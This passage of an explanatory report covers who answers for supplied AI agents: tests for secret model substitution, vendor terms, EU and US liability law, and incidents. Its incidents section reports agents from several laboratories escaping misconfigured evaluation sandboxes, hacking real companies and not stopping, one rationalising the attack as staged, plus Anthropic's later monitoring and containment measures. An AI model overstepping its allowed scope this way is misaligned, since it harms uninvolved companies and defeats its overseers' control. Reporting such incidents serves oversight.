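3. Measure how much the two sets of answers differ.
4. Raise an alarm only if the difference is larger than an honest service would produce in, say, 5% of tests.

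Suppose the insurer tests the model by describing a claim and asking whether it looks suspicious. The promised model outputs "yes" 80% of the time, and a cheaper model does so 40% of the time. In 200 requests, the promised model would output "yes" 160 times on average, and 150 times or fewer in about 5% of tests. The insurer therefore sets its alarm to go off at 150 or fewer.

If the vendor has replaced the model completely, the insurer can expect about 80 yeses, and the alarm is almost certain to go off. But if the vendor sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, the share of yeses is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. The insurer can then expect 152 yeses, and the alarm goes off only about 40% of the time.

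An insurer that ran this test on an honest vendor every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It could require a second alarm on fresh answers before accusing the vendor. This would cut the chance of a false accusation from 5% to 0.25% per test, but it would also cut the chance of catching the one-in-ten substitution from 40% to 16%. More requests or more revealing prompts would improve both figures.

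The calculation also assumes that honest vendors all serve a model in the same way, which they don't. For instance, they may use different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the answers are. A test with a single reference would mistake this difference for the substitution of another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead compares a service with a range of legitimate settings and looks for answers that would be unusual for the promised model at any temperature.

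The method had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services that offered one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. In 13 of 16 tests with a substitute model, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time.

If those rates held for the insurer, the difference between them would be about 0.62. A penalty of roughly $32,000, well within the $120,000 liability cap in the earlier example, would deter a vendor that could save $20,000 by substituting models. The vendor would first have to accept the test as evidence. The tester must also be able to calculate how likely the promised model was to write each answer, which is much easier with an open model than with one that only its developer can run.

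A vendor that recognises the test prompts could answer them with the promised model and use the cheaper one for everything else. The insurer should therefore vary its tests, make them look like ordinary claims, and have a reference for each.

### What substitution audits have found

The highest measured rates of apparent substitution come from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models*, published in March 2026, examines "shadow APIs", which offer access to well-known models at lower prices or in regions where the developers don't sell them. The audit identified 17 such services and tested 24 of their endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to). Eleven endpoints (46%) failed a test for the promised model's characteristic patterns, and three more gave answers that differed substantially from the official service's.

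Some shadow services also scored lower than the official service on a measure of harmful output, and others scored nearly twice as high. These results don't show that AI laboratories or established cloud companies substitute models. But they matter to the insurer if vendor B rents its model through a cheap reseller, which would then be another upstream vendor.

Many audit methods also assume access that customers don't have. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that customers of commercial services usually see a fixed interface and can't control sampling settings or read internal logs. The insurer has even less access to the laboratory's model, because it reaches that model only through vendor B's agent, which returns just a fraud score.

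The insurer could still test the service as a whole by submitting the same invented claims every month and comparing the scores. If the scores shifted suddenly, the insurer would know that something in vendor B's service had changed, but not whether it was the model, the instructions or the software around them. The change would be a breach only if vendor B had promised to keep that part the same or to give notice of changes.

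### What vendors disclose, and what operators report

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that developers of AI agents disclose plenty about capabilities and applications but little about safety and risk management. Their paper, *The AI Agent Index*, presents a public database of deployed agents, compiled from published information and correspondence with developers. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 widely used products under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety.

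The insurer could use the same headings as a questionnaire for vendors A and B. The evaluation questions could cover who tested the agent and on which rules. The autonomy and control questions could cover which actions need approval and who can stop the agent. The answers would be the vendors' own accounts. A vendor may have run tests without publishing the results, or may have published good results from easy tests it chose.

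Researchers can check some disclosures against what a product does. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) uses a language model to compare the privacy policies of 4,592 connections between custom GPTs and outside services with the data those connections collect. Only 5.8% of the connections clearly disclosed their data collection, and several collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibits.

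OpenAI requires the makers of such GPTs to link to a privacy policy but doesn't review the policy's content, according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). Of the 109 outside domains in that study, 92 had a policy the researchers could open. One of the bad links was a placeholder address that the maker had never replaced, which a store would accept if it checked only that a link was present.

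These comparisons cover which data a service requests, but not what it does with the data afterwards. A privacy policy could accurately list every item that vendor B receives from the insurer and still misstate when vendor B deletes the data.

Evidence about how operators supervise the agents they buy is weaker, because much of it comes from companies' own accounts. The firms that told Reid and colleagues they rarely connect agents on purpose may not know about every connection their staff have made. Reid and colleagues also note that researchers often disagree about how to measure the failure rate of even a single agent.

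Studies of agent stores can't fill this gap, because they cover products that anyone can look up. Liu and colleagues' sample, for example, leaves out skills that companies deploy privately. To find out how often vendor A's orchestrator breaks the payment rule, the insurer would have to count the attempts in its own gateway log.

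## What contracts and laws say about rule-breaking by supplied agents

When a vendor's agent breaks a rule, the insurer's remedies against the vendor depend on contracts and the law. Each company has a contract only with its direct suppliers and customers. If claimants' files leak from the laboratory, the insurer can claim against vendor B, and vendor B can claim against the laboratory. The insurer could also try to sue the laboratory for negligence, but British and American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between companies that have no contract with each other.

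### How far a duty travels

Liability caps limit how much each customer can recover from its supplier. Suppose the leak does the insurer $400,000 of harm, and both sets of standard terms cap liability at twelve months of fees. The insurer pays vendor B $120,000 a year, so it can recover at most that amount from vendor B. Vendor B pays the laboratory $60,000 a year to serve all its customers, so it can recover at most $60,000 from the laboratory.

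| Company | Harm suffered or damages paid | Most it can recover from its supplier | Loss it is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $400,000 | $120,000 | $280,000 |
| Vendor B | $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Laboratory | $60,000 | – | $60,000 |

The leak happened at the laboratory, but the laboratory bears only 15% of the harm. If the same leak affected ten customers like the insurer, vendor B would owe them up to $1.2 million and could still recover only $60,000.

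The volunteers who maintain the tool server aren't liable for damage it causes, because common open-source licences, such as the MIT licence, supply software "as is" and exclude that liability. The insurer also can't pass the loss from a bad update to vendor A, which didn't choose or supply the server.

A duty can reach companies further down the supply chain if each company has to impose it on its own supplier. Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires this for personal data. A company that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before it brings in a subcontractor. It must bind the subcontractor to the same data-protection duties, and it remains fully liable to the customer if the subcontractor fails to meet them. So if the insurer's claimants live in the EU and vendor B processes their files on the insurer's behalf, vendor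 B is liable to the insurer if the laboratory breaches those duties.

Vendor B may still promise more than its supplier allows. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate some models as "Covered Models" and retain customers' inputs to them for safety reviews. This right overrides any special retention commitment, including an agreement to keep no data. If vendor B promises the insurer that no supplier will keep a medical file and then moves its agent to a Covered Model, vendor B breaks its promise even though Anthropic has acted within its own terms.

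A laboratory can impose rules of conduct on its customers much more easily. Anthropic's updated usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to the law firm Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), it covers companies that reach the model through a cloud provider or reseller, as well as the end users of products built on it. A company with a customer-facing chatbot may therefore be held responsible for what its users type. If claimants misused the insurer's system, the laboratory could cut off vendor B, and the insurer would lose its fraud check.

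### What the model vendors' terms provide

Hua and colleagues reported the twelve-month caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, but other clauses also affect what a customer can recover. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are dated 17 June 2025 and still carried that date in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. The second column below describes OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, which a January 2026 edition replaced.

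| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | None on accuracy or fitness for a purpose | It will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Cap on liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months |
| What the cap leaves out | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the customer's fees |
| Claims the vendor will defend | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
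| When the customer may leave | At any time | After an uncured serious breach or certain adverse changes |

An indemnity is a promise to cover legal claims against someone else. Both companies promise to defend a customer accused of infringing intellectual property, but a claim over a leaked medical file is a different kind of claim. Both also exclude infringement claims that arise from combining their service with other companies' products, as the insurer's system does.

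Customers give indemnities too. Under the May 2025 agreement, an OpenAI customer covers claims by outsiders that relate to the customer's application. An Anthropic customer covers claims related to the data it submits, except to the extent that Anthropic's breach or violation of the law caused them. These indemnities have no cap, so if a claimant sued the laboratory over a file that vendor B had sent it, vendor B might have to pay for the laboratory's entire defence. The laboratory's liability to vendor B for its own mistakes, however, would be capped at a year's fees.

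Several vendors also make the customer answer for what an agent does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover apps that connect ChatGPT to outside services. A customer is "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps". Another clause covers agents that act for the customer:

> "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf."

The customer must also supervise these agents in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. Anthropic's wording is similar but less emphatic: "Customer is responsible for all activity under its account."

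Meta's new terms for business users, scheduled for 30 October, go further. According to the National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, customers are "solely responsible" for Meta's AI features and bear every risk of using them. A business accepts the terms by continuing to use Meta's products. Separate terms require the business to indemnify Meta for claims arising from its use of Meta's customer-service agents. If the insurer used such an agent on WhatsApp and the agent misstated what a policy covered, the insurer could face the claimant's complaint and also have to pay Meta's legal defence costs.

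These clauses divide responsibility between the vendor and its customer. They don't bind a claimant who never accepted them, and they don't cancel the vendor's other promises. Anthropic, for example, must still keep a customer's data confidential and may not train models on it. A customer who proves a breach of that duty can claim damages up to the cap.

These examples come from three of the largest vendors, so they are weak evidence of what smaller vendors offer. The Loyal Agents catalogue sorts AI companies' terms by how they describe the legal relationship with the customer. It classes OpenAI's January 2026 agreement as an express disclaimer of agency, because the agreement calls OpenAI and the customer "independent contractors". Such a clause makes it harder for an operator to argue that the vendor acted as its representative and owed it loyalty.

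### Which clauses act as penalties

A service credit is a reduction in fees when a service misses an agreed standard, usually for availability. (In OpenAI's agreement, "Service Credits" are prepayments by the customer.) If vendor B gave the insurer a 10% credit for a bad month, it would lose $1,000. A credit of that size can't deter a breach that earns vendor B $20,000, even if the insurer always detects it. The credit also doesn't apply to a leak if the standard covers only availability.

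The other common clauses differ in whom they cost:

| Clause | Who loses when a party uses it | Does it penalise a vendor for a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | The vendor, up to its cap | Yes, if the customer can prove breach and loss |
| Termination by the customer | The vendor, through lost fees | Yes, unless leaving costs the customer more |
| Suspension by the vendor | The customer | No |
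| Intellectual property indemnity | The vendor | Only for infringement |
| Audit right or notice of changes | Nobody directly | No, but it can raise the chance of detecting a breach |

Suspension is the fastest sanction in the model vendors' terms, and only the vendor can impose it. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the usage rules, or if the law would make the service much more expensive to provide. It is not liable for the consequences of the suspension. A customer has no matching right to withhold payment while it investigates the vendor.

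A customer can always stop sending work to a vendor's agents, but it may still owe the vendor money. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, fees were non-refundable, and if the agreement ended, a customer that had committed to a minimum spend owed the rest of it immediately, unless the customer had terminated for OpenAI's breach. A customer that left over a suspected breach could therefore have to pay the rest of its commitment.

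Audit clauses give customers less access than the name implies. OpenAI agreed to supply, once a year on request, an independent auditor's report on its security controls. The report could help vendor B judge OpenAI's security, but the clause did not give vendor B a right to inspect what happened to a particular file. The report was also confidential, so vendor B could share it with its own staff and contractors but not with a customer such as the insurer.

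Notice clauses have a similar gap. OpenAI had to notify customers of an update that materially reduced what the service could do, and customers then had five business days to give notice of termination. A retuned model that flags different claims as fraudulent may still do as much as before, so vendor B might receive no notice to pass on.

The insurer could ask vendor B to agree to a fixed payment for each breach, but contract law limits its size. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law, treats an unreasonably large fixed sum as an unenforceable penalty. Whether a sum is reasonable depends on the expected or actual loss and on how hard the loss is to prove. English courts are more lenient and refuse to enforce a sum as a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the insurer's legitimate interest in having the contract performed.

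This conflicts with the deterrence condition, which required a $200,000 penalty when the insurer could detect only one breach in ten. If each breach costs the insurer about $30,000, a US court might well refuse to enforce that penalty. The insurer would do better to negotiate for audits, which would lower the penalty it needs.

### Who should answer for a rented model

A vendor that builds agents on someone else's model often refuses to guarantee the agents' conduct because it does not own the model. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, sets out the argument. The vendor rents the model on standard terms it can't negotiate. It can't see the training data or test every possible answer, and it may learn of a change to the model at the same time as everyone else. A guarantee would give it a liability it could not pass on to the lab that made the model.

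Customers reply that the vendor chose the laboratory, built its product on the laboratory's model and charges for the combined service. The same dispute arose over cloud computing, when vendors wanted to treat a cloud outage like a power cut. According to Mondaq's article, customers resisted, and vendors dealt with the risk through backup systems, insurance and higher prices. But a cloud outage mainly makes a service unavailable, while a change to a model can alter the agent's decisions even though the service seems to work normally, a problem that backup servers do not solve.

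The article's answer is to divide the promises according to what the vendor controls. For vendor B, the division might look like this:

| Subject | What vendor B controls | A promise it could reasonably make |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud scores | Its tests and instructions, but not the model | A minimum accuracy on agreed test claims |
| Medical files | Its own storage and its choice of suppliers | Deletion within 30 days, and no unlisted recipients |
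| Permissions | Which tools its agent can call | No calls outside an agreed list |
| Records | Its own logs | A signed log for every claim |
| Model changes | When it adopts a new model, if the laboratory still offers the old one | Notice, and fresh tests before the change |

This seems fair to both sides. Vendor B's lack of control is a good reason not to guarantee every fraud score, but it does not excuse sending a file to an unlisted service. Even if the laboratory insists on retaining data, vendor B can remove names before sending a file, or rent a different model.

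Mondaq's article is practitioners' opinion and mostly concerns customers who can negotiate. A company that pays vendor B $10,000 a month may get none of these promises. The article also suggests that customers seek rights directly from the model's developer, but says this may not be feasible. The insurer can still follow one of the article's suggestions on its own, by reducing an agent's authority at the gateway until the agent passes new tests.

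### Disputes between more than two companies

Both model vendors send disputes to private arbitration. Anthropic first allows 45 days for informal talks. A single arbitrator then decides the case in Dublin or San Francisco, depending on where the customer is. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed 60 days for these talks.

An arbitrator normally has power only over parties that agreed to the arbitration. If the insurer claims against vendor B, and vendor B claims against the laboratory, two arbitrators may therefore hear the same facts separately. The first could find that the file leaked through the laboratory and hold vendor B responsible for its subcontractor, while the second finds that the laboratory did nothing wrong. Vendor B would then pay the insurer and recover nothing from the laboratory. The signed joint log that Reid and colleagues propose would make contradictory findings less likely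 if both arbitrators accepted it as evidence.

Standard terms can also release the vendor from claims before any dispute begins. On 10 November, OpenAI published terms for businesses on ChatGPT with a broad arbitration clause. Lawyers told Digiday that the terms might also cover claims from before a business signed up. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, OpenAI changed the terms on 18 November, hours after Digiday asked about them, and said it had not intended the earlier wording to have that effect. The new version limits the release to claims arising from a business's own agent on the platform, including the use of customer data with that agent. This helps publishers with copyright claims, but a company that runs such an agent still releases the claims that matter most to it.

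A single agreement that every member signs could replace the chain of separate contracts. Payment card networks already work this way. Banks that join a network accept its rulebook, its procedure for disputed payments and its fines, even though most of them have no contract with each other. A similar agreement for agents could let the insurer bring vendor B and the laboratory into one procedure, with the same definitions, evidence and arbitrator for all three. It could also give the insurer a direct claim against the laboratory. But the laboratory would have to agree to join, and its current terms already protect it well.

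### EU rules on suppliers and components

Law can impose duties that a vendor would refuse in a contract. Article 25 of the EU AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems, which include certain uses in hiring, credit and insurance. Most duties fall on the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

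Article 25 also requires any company that supplies a model, tool or other component for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

The insurer's claims system is probably not high-risk, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not the handling of claims. But if the insurer started using vendor A's orchestrator to set health premiums, and vendor A had not designed it for a high-risk use, the insurer would become the provider. Vendor A would then have to share technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. That information would give the insurer some of the access it lacks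 under standard terms.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that breaks its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This fine does not cover a supplier's duty to make a written agreement, so national rules would determine the penalty for a supplier that refuses. None of this applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as insurance pricing and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

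The EU's new Product Liability Directive starts sooner and relies on compensation instead of fines. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless.

The manufacturer of the whole product is liable. So is the maker of a defective component, if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. The injured person can claim the full amount from either, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes that person. Open-source software that volunteers supply outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a manufacturer that builds it into a product can be liable for its defects.

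Under the directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant refuses to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce, although the defendant can rebut this presumption. This may be the directive's most useful provision for a claimant facing several vendors with private logs. Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme treats a missing log similarly.

The directive helps the insurer's claimants more than the insurer. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for work. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a claimant who became clinically depressed after a leak might have a case, but the leak alone is not enough.

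Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person can claim compensation for distress caused by unlawful handling of their data. If several companies are responsible, each is liable for all the damage, and one that pays in full can recover the others' shares from them. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

### California's law and the bills in Congress

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law sets no fine, so a defendant found liable pays whatever damages a court awards under existing rules. A defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was at fault.

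As worded, AB 316 stops every company that developed, modified or used the AI from defending itself by blaming the software. Anita Srinivasan, a master's student in law writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, objects that it doesn't specify which company loses this defence when several companies' agents interact, but the wording covers all of them. Her objection would apply better to how damages are divided. Vendor A, vendor B and the insurer can still blame each other, and AB 316 has no rule for dividing the damages among them.

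No federal statute deals with liability for AI agents, but older law covers much of what they do. The law firm Dickinson Wright explains in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that US agency law treats a program as the instrument of whoever uses it, so a company can't present its agent as an independent wrongdoer. Hacking laws are harder to apply because they generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and a company may not know that its agent has broken into a computer. A vendor can also be directly liable, as a job applicant argued in *Mobley v. Workday*.

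The AI Agent Accountability Act would make the hacking laws easier to apply. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions:

| Who | When liable | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of an agent | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking | Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
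| Developer of an agent | It knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack, and did not take reasonable safeguards | Civil and criminal liability |
| Either | It commits, attempts or conspires to commit a hacking offence | Federal or state attorneys general can sue to stop it |

The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright's article appeared on 9 November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. Hawley predicts that liability would make developers train their agents more carefully, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Deterrence theory supports this prediction, but only for breaches that somebody can detect and trace.

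The bill would matter to the insurer if its orchestrator broke into another company's system. It would not clearly cover vendor B keeping files that the insurer had willingly sent it. Much would also depend on how courts interpreted "recklessly", which normally means that a person knew of a risk and ignored it. For an AI agent, the word might refer to the agent's own conduct or to the operator's decision to run it.

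Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is a separate bill with a similar name. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that he introduced it on 21 July after releasing a draft in June. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the draft would require providers of users' agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep records that users can review. An agent would need the user's specific consent to pass its authority to other agents. The provider would also owe the user duties that no contract could waive, so a "solely responsible" clause could not remove them. If the final law kept these rules, they would apply to the assistant agents that claimants use to upload documents. The insurer has no contract that lets it control those agents.

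### Dividing the harm among several vendors

Srinivasan argues that existing law assumes a person chose which AI systems would work together. But an orchestrator may select other companies' agents while it runs. The US doctrine on component parts, which distinguishes the maker of a part from the company that assembles the product, is therefore hard to apply. A court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer "assembled" a product when the orchestrator selected agents the developer had never heard of.

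She suggests three ways to divide liability. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the full amount from any responsible company, which then has to recover the others' shares. Under proportional fault, each company pays only its own share. Under the third option, the developer of the orchestrating agent is presumed to bear primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

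Suppose vendor A's orchestrator passes a claimant's file to vendor B's agent, which passes it to vendor C's agent. The file leaks, which causes the claimant $300,000 of harm. A court with complete logs would assign 20% of the fault to vendor A, 50% to vendor B and 30% to vendor C, but vendor C is bankrupt.

| Rule | Claimant receives | Vendor A bears | Vendor B bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability, with C's share split in proportion to fault | $300,000 | About $86,000 | About $214,000 |
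| Proportional fault | $210,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Presumption against vendor A, which has no evidence to rebut it | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |

Joint and several liability protects the claimant if vendor C goes bankrupt and gives the solvent vendors a reason to check whom they work with. It also makes a careful company pay for a careless one, and may lead large vendors to refuse to connect with small ones. The EU uses this rule in both the GDPR and the Product Liability Directive. California mixes the first two rules. In injury cases, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and distress.

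Proportional fault makes each vendor pay according to its own conduct, as deterrence requires. But it depends on accurate attribution, which automated methods can't yet provide even with a full log. Without logs, the claimant may be unable to prove any company's share and could receive nothing.

The presumption solves this problem for the claimant, who knows whom to sue. It also gives vendor A a strong reason to record every handover, since only evidence can reduce what it pays. These benefits make the presumption attractive where the orchestrator chooses the other agents. In the insurer's system, however, vendor A had no say in the insurer's choice of vendor B. A presumption against whoever selected the other agents would be fairer, and here it would fall on the insurer.

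Srinivasan wants legislatures to require a log at every handover between agents, whichever rule they adopt. The log would show which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Her proposals come from a short legal essay, and no court or legislature has tested them together. The logging requirement would help the insurer under all three rules, because it cannot obtain vendor B's records under standard terms. However, a vendor could still omit the handover that leaked a file from its log.

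## Incidents and court cases

Contracts and laws set out who is responsible for a supplied agent, but companies don't always use the remedies they have. Some cases from the past few years are documented well enough to show who noticed the breach, who could stop the component and who paid. The most detailed accounts come from AI laboratories that had hired the same company to test their models.

### Security tests that reached real companies

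Before AI laboratories release a model, they measure how well it can break into computers, often hiring outside firms to run the tests. Irregular, an Israeli security company, ran capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. The laboratory supplied the model, and Irregular supplied the simulated machines, which should have had no internet connection. A configuration error connected them to the internet, and agents from four laboratories used the connection to enter the systems of real companies.

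Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular as the testing partner in all three cases it describes. The table also draws on a statement by OpenAI (2026) and two press reports, Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* and ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

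| Laboratory and model | What the agent entered | Who told the laboratory | Did the agent stop by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Nobody; it found the case itself | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | A security company, one of 15 systems that ran its harmful software | Nobody; it found the case itself | No |
| Anthropic, a research model | One company's application | Nobody; it found the case itself | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |
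| OpenAI, model not named | A website with the same name as the fictional target | Irregular | Not reported |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | One company's systems | Irregular | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini | Three companies' systems | Irregular | Yes, in all three cases, according to Google |

It is hard to say which rule the agents broke. In the prompt for its own tests, Anthropic told the agent that it was in a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the hidden text. The two companies were relying on prevention alone, and nobody had written a conduct rule for an agent that found a way out. The law still forbids breaking into a stranger's computer. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then persuaded itself that everything was staged.

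The error went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April and Google's from May. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. It found all three cases by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later and, according to ETV Bharat, told all the affected laboratories in late July. The dates suggest that Anthropic's search led Irregular to warn its other customers, although Irregular may have been checking its own records by then.

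Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. PyPI, a public registry of software packages, was the only outside party that stopped any of the activity. Its automated security system removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, though nobody at PyPI knew that the package came from a laboratory's test.

Monitoring helped contain a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access for a test, and some of them went beyond the test's scope. OpenAI reports that the test began on 25 July and that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection, but three days is still a long time for an agent that works at machine speed.

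### Whom the laboratories blamed

Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the company's supplier, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, has largely accepted this. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he attributes the incidents to human error and time pressure, and says Irregular fixed the problem on "the same day where everything happened". He presumably means the day Irregular learned of it, because the connection had been open since at least April.

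Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two companies. It says either one could have checked the internet connection before the tests or read the logs more thoroughly afterwards. The decisive mistake would therefore be the faulty configuration under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but would lie with whoever should have caught it under Chen and colleagues'. Anthropic does not say which company that was.

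The companies also disagree about how many breaches there were. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes Irregular's argument that the cases came "from a single evaluation scenario" and were therefore "not materially separate incidents". A critic named Woodward replied that a shared cause doesn't make them a single incident. Anthropic's account fits his view better, since it describes three incidents in three fictional scenarios, involving six runs.

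The way breaches are counted matters when a contract charges for each one. At $10,000 per breach, Anthropic's cases would cost Irregular $10,000 if each cause counted as one breach, $30,000 if each incident did and $60,000 if each run did. Similarly, the insurer's contract should specify whether vendor B's agent would commit one breach or 40 if a faulty update made it leak 40 files in one night.

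### What the companies changed and paid

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. By the end of August it had resumed the external ones, under conditions described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and somebody verifies this before every evaluation.
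- The model first tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision.
- The evaluator confirms that the task can be solved, because agents look for other routes when it can't.
- The prompt says what is in and out of scope, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment.
- A monitor watches each run as it happens, and ends the run if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

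Almost all of these measures are preventive. Anthropic mentions no penalty for an evaluator that breaks its commitment, though it can always withhold its models. It also admits that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", and that it had generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts after the tests were over.

The other laboratories reported less. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, monitoring and stop conditions with its testers. Google's Heather Adkins said the company had worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Meta promised a full retrospective.

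Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions a refund, damages or an end to the relationship, and both thank Irregular for its cooperation. Irregular paused the affected OpenAI evaluations, repaired its environment and had to explain itself in public. It may also have lost business, but no figures are available. Of Cranefield and Oren's four types of remedy, the laboratories chose changes to prevent a repeat and announced no sanction.

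The laboratories may be lenient for two reasons. They are partly at fault themselves, and Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. They also need outside testers before they can release a model, and few firms have Irregular's experience, so penalising Irregular would harm them too.

The companies whose systems the agents entered had no part in this. One lost credentials and had several hundred rows of production data exposed. Anthropic says it is helping the companies it reached to repair the damage, but does not say who pays for their time. The companies have no contract with Anthropic or Irregular, so they would have to rely on the general law for compensation.

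A buyer might not learn that an error affected it. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that an evaluator may discover a faulty configuration months after a test and be unable to tell which customers' runs used it. It argues that contracts should cover both the particular engagement and the evaluator's underlying infrastructure. The insurer could similarly ask vendor B to record the software version and settings used for each fraud check, and to accept a duty to tell the insurer which checks were affected by any fault discovered later.

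### Salesloft Drift and the revocation of access

Irregular's customers could simply stop a test. It is harder to cut off a component that hundreds of companies use every day, as happened in August 2025 with Drift, an AI chat product that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Drift passed the buyers' details to each business's account at Salesforce, which stores customer records. To do this, it held an access token for each account. An access token is a digital key that lets one service use another without a password.

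Attackers stole these tokens from Salesloft, which owned Drift, and used them between 8 and 18 August to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. The chat agent did not break any rule itself. The attackers used permissions that customers had given it, so a customer's logs showed a trusted component reading records it was allowed to read.

Salesloft, Salesforce or an individual customer could cut the connection, though a customer could do so only for its own account. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that linked Drift to Salesforce. This protected all customers at once, including those that had not yet heard of the problem. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, said it was notified only on 23 August.

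Revoking the tokens did not fully contain the breach, for three reasons. It came after the theft, so the attackers still had the data they had copied. That data contained further keys, because customers had pasted them into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen material and replaced them all. The first revocation also covered too few connections. On 28 August, Google's security analysts reported that the attackers had also used Drift's email connection to reach a small number of Google Workspace accounts, and they advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Google and Salesforce then disabled further connections, and Salesloft took Drift offline in early September.

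One customer, the identity company Okta, reported that it blocked the attempt on its account because it had already restricted the network addresses from which anyone could use its tokens. The insurer could apply the same restriction to the credentials it gives vendor A's orchestrator, so that a thief who copied them could not use them from another machine.

The revocation is difficult to judge as a penalty. Salesloft lost the use of its product for weeks, which probably cost it far more than a service credit would have. But customers also lost a tool they were paying for, whether or not anybody had stolen their data. Salesforce restored its connection to Salesloft's other products on 7 September and left Drift disconnected, so the measure depended more on the remaining danger than on anyone's guilt. Salesloft also had not chosen to break a rule for profit, so the loss of Drift would at most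 deter careless storage of keys. A single case can't show whether other vendors have become more careful.

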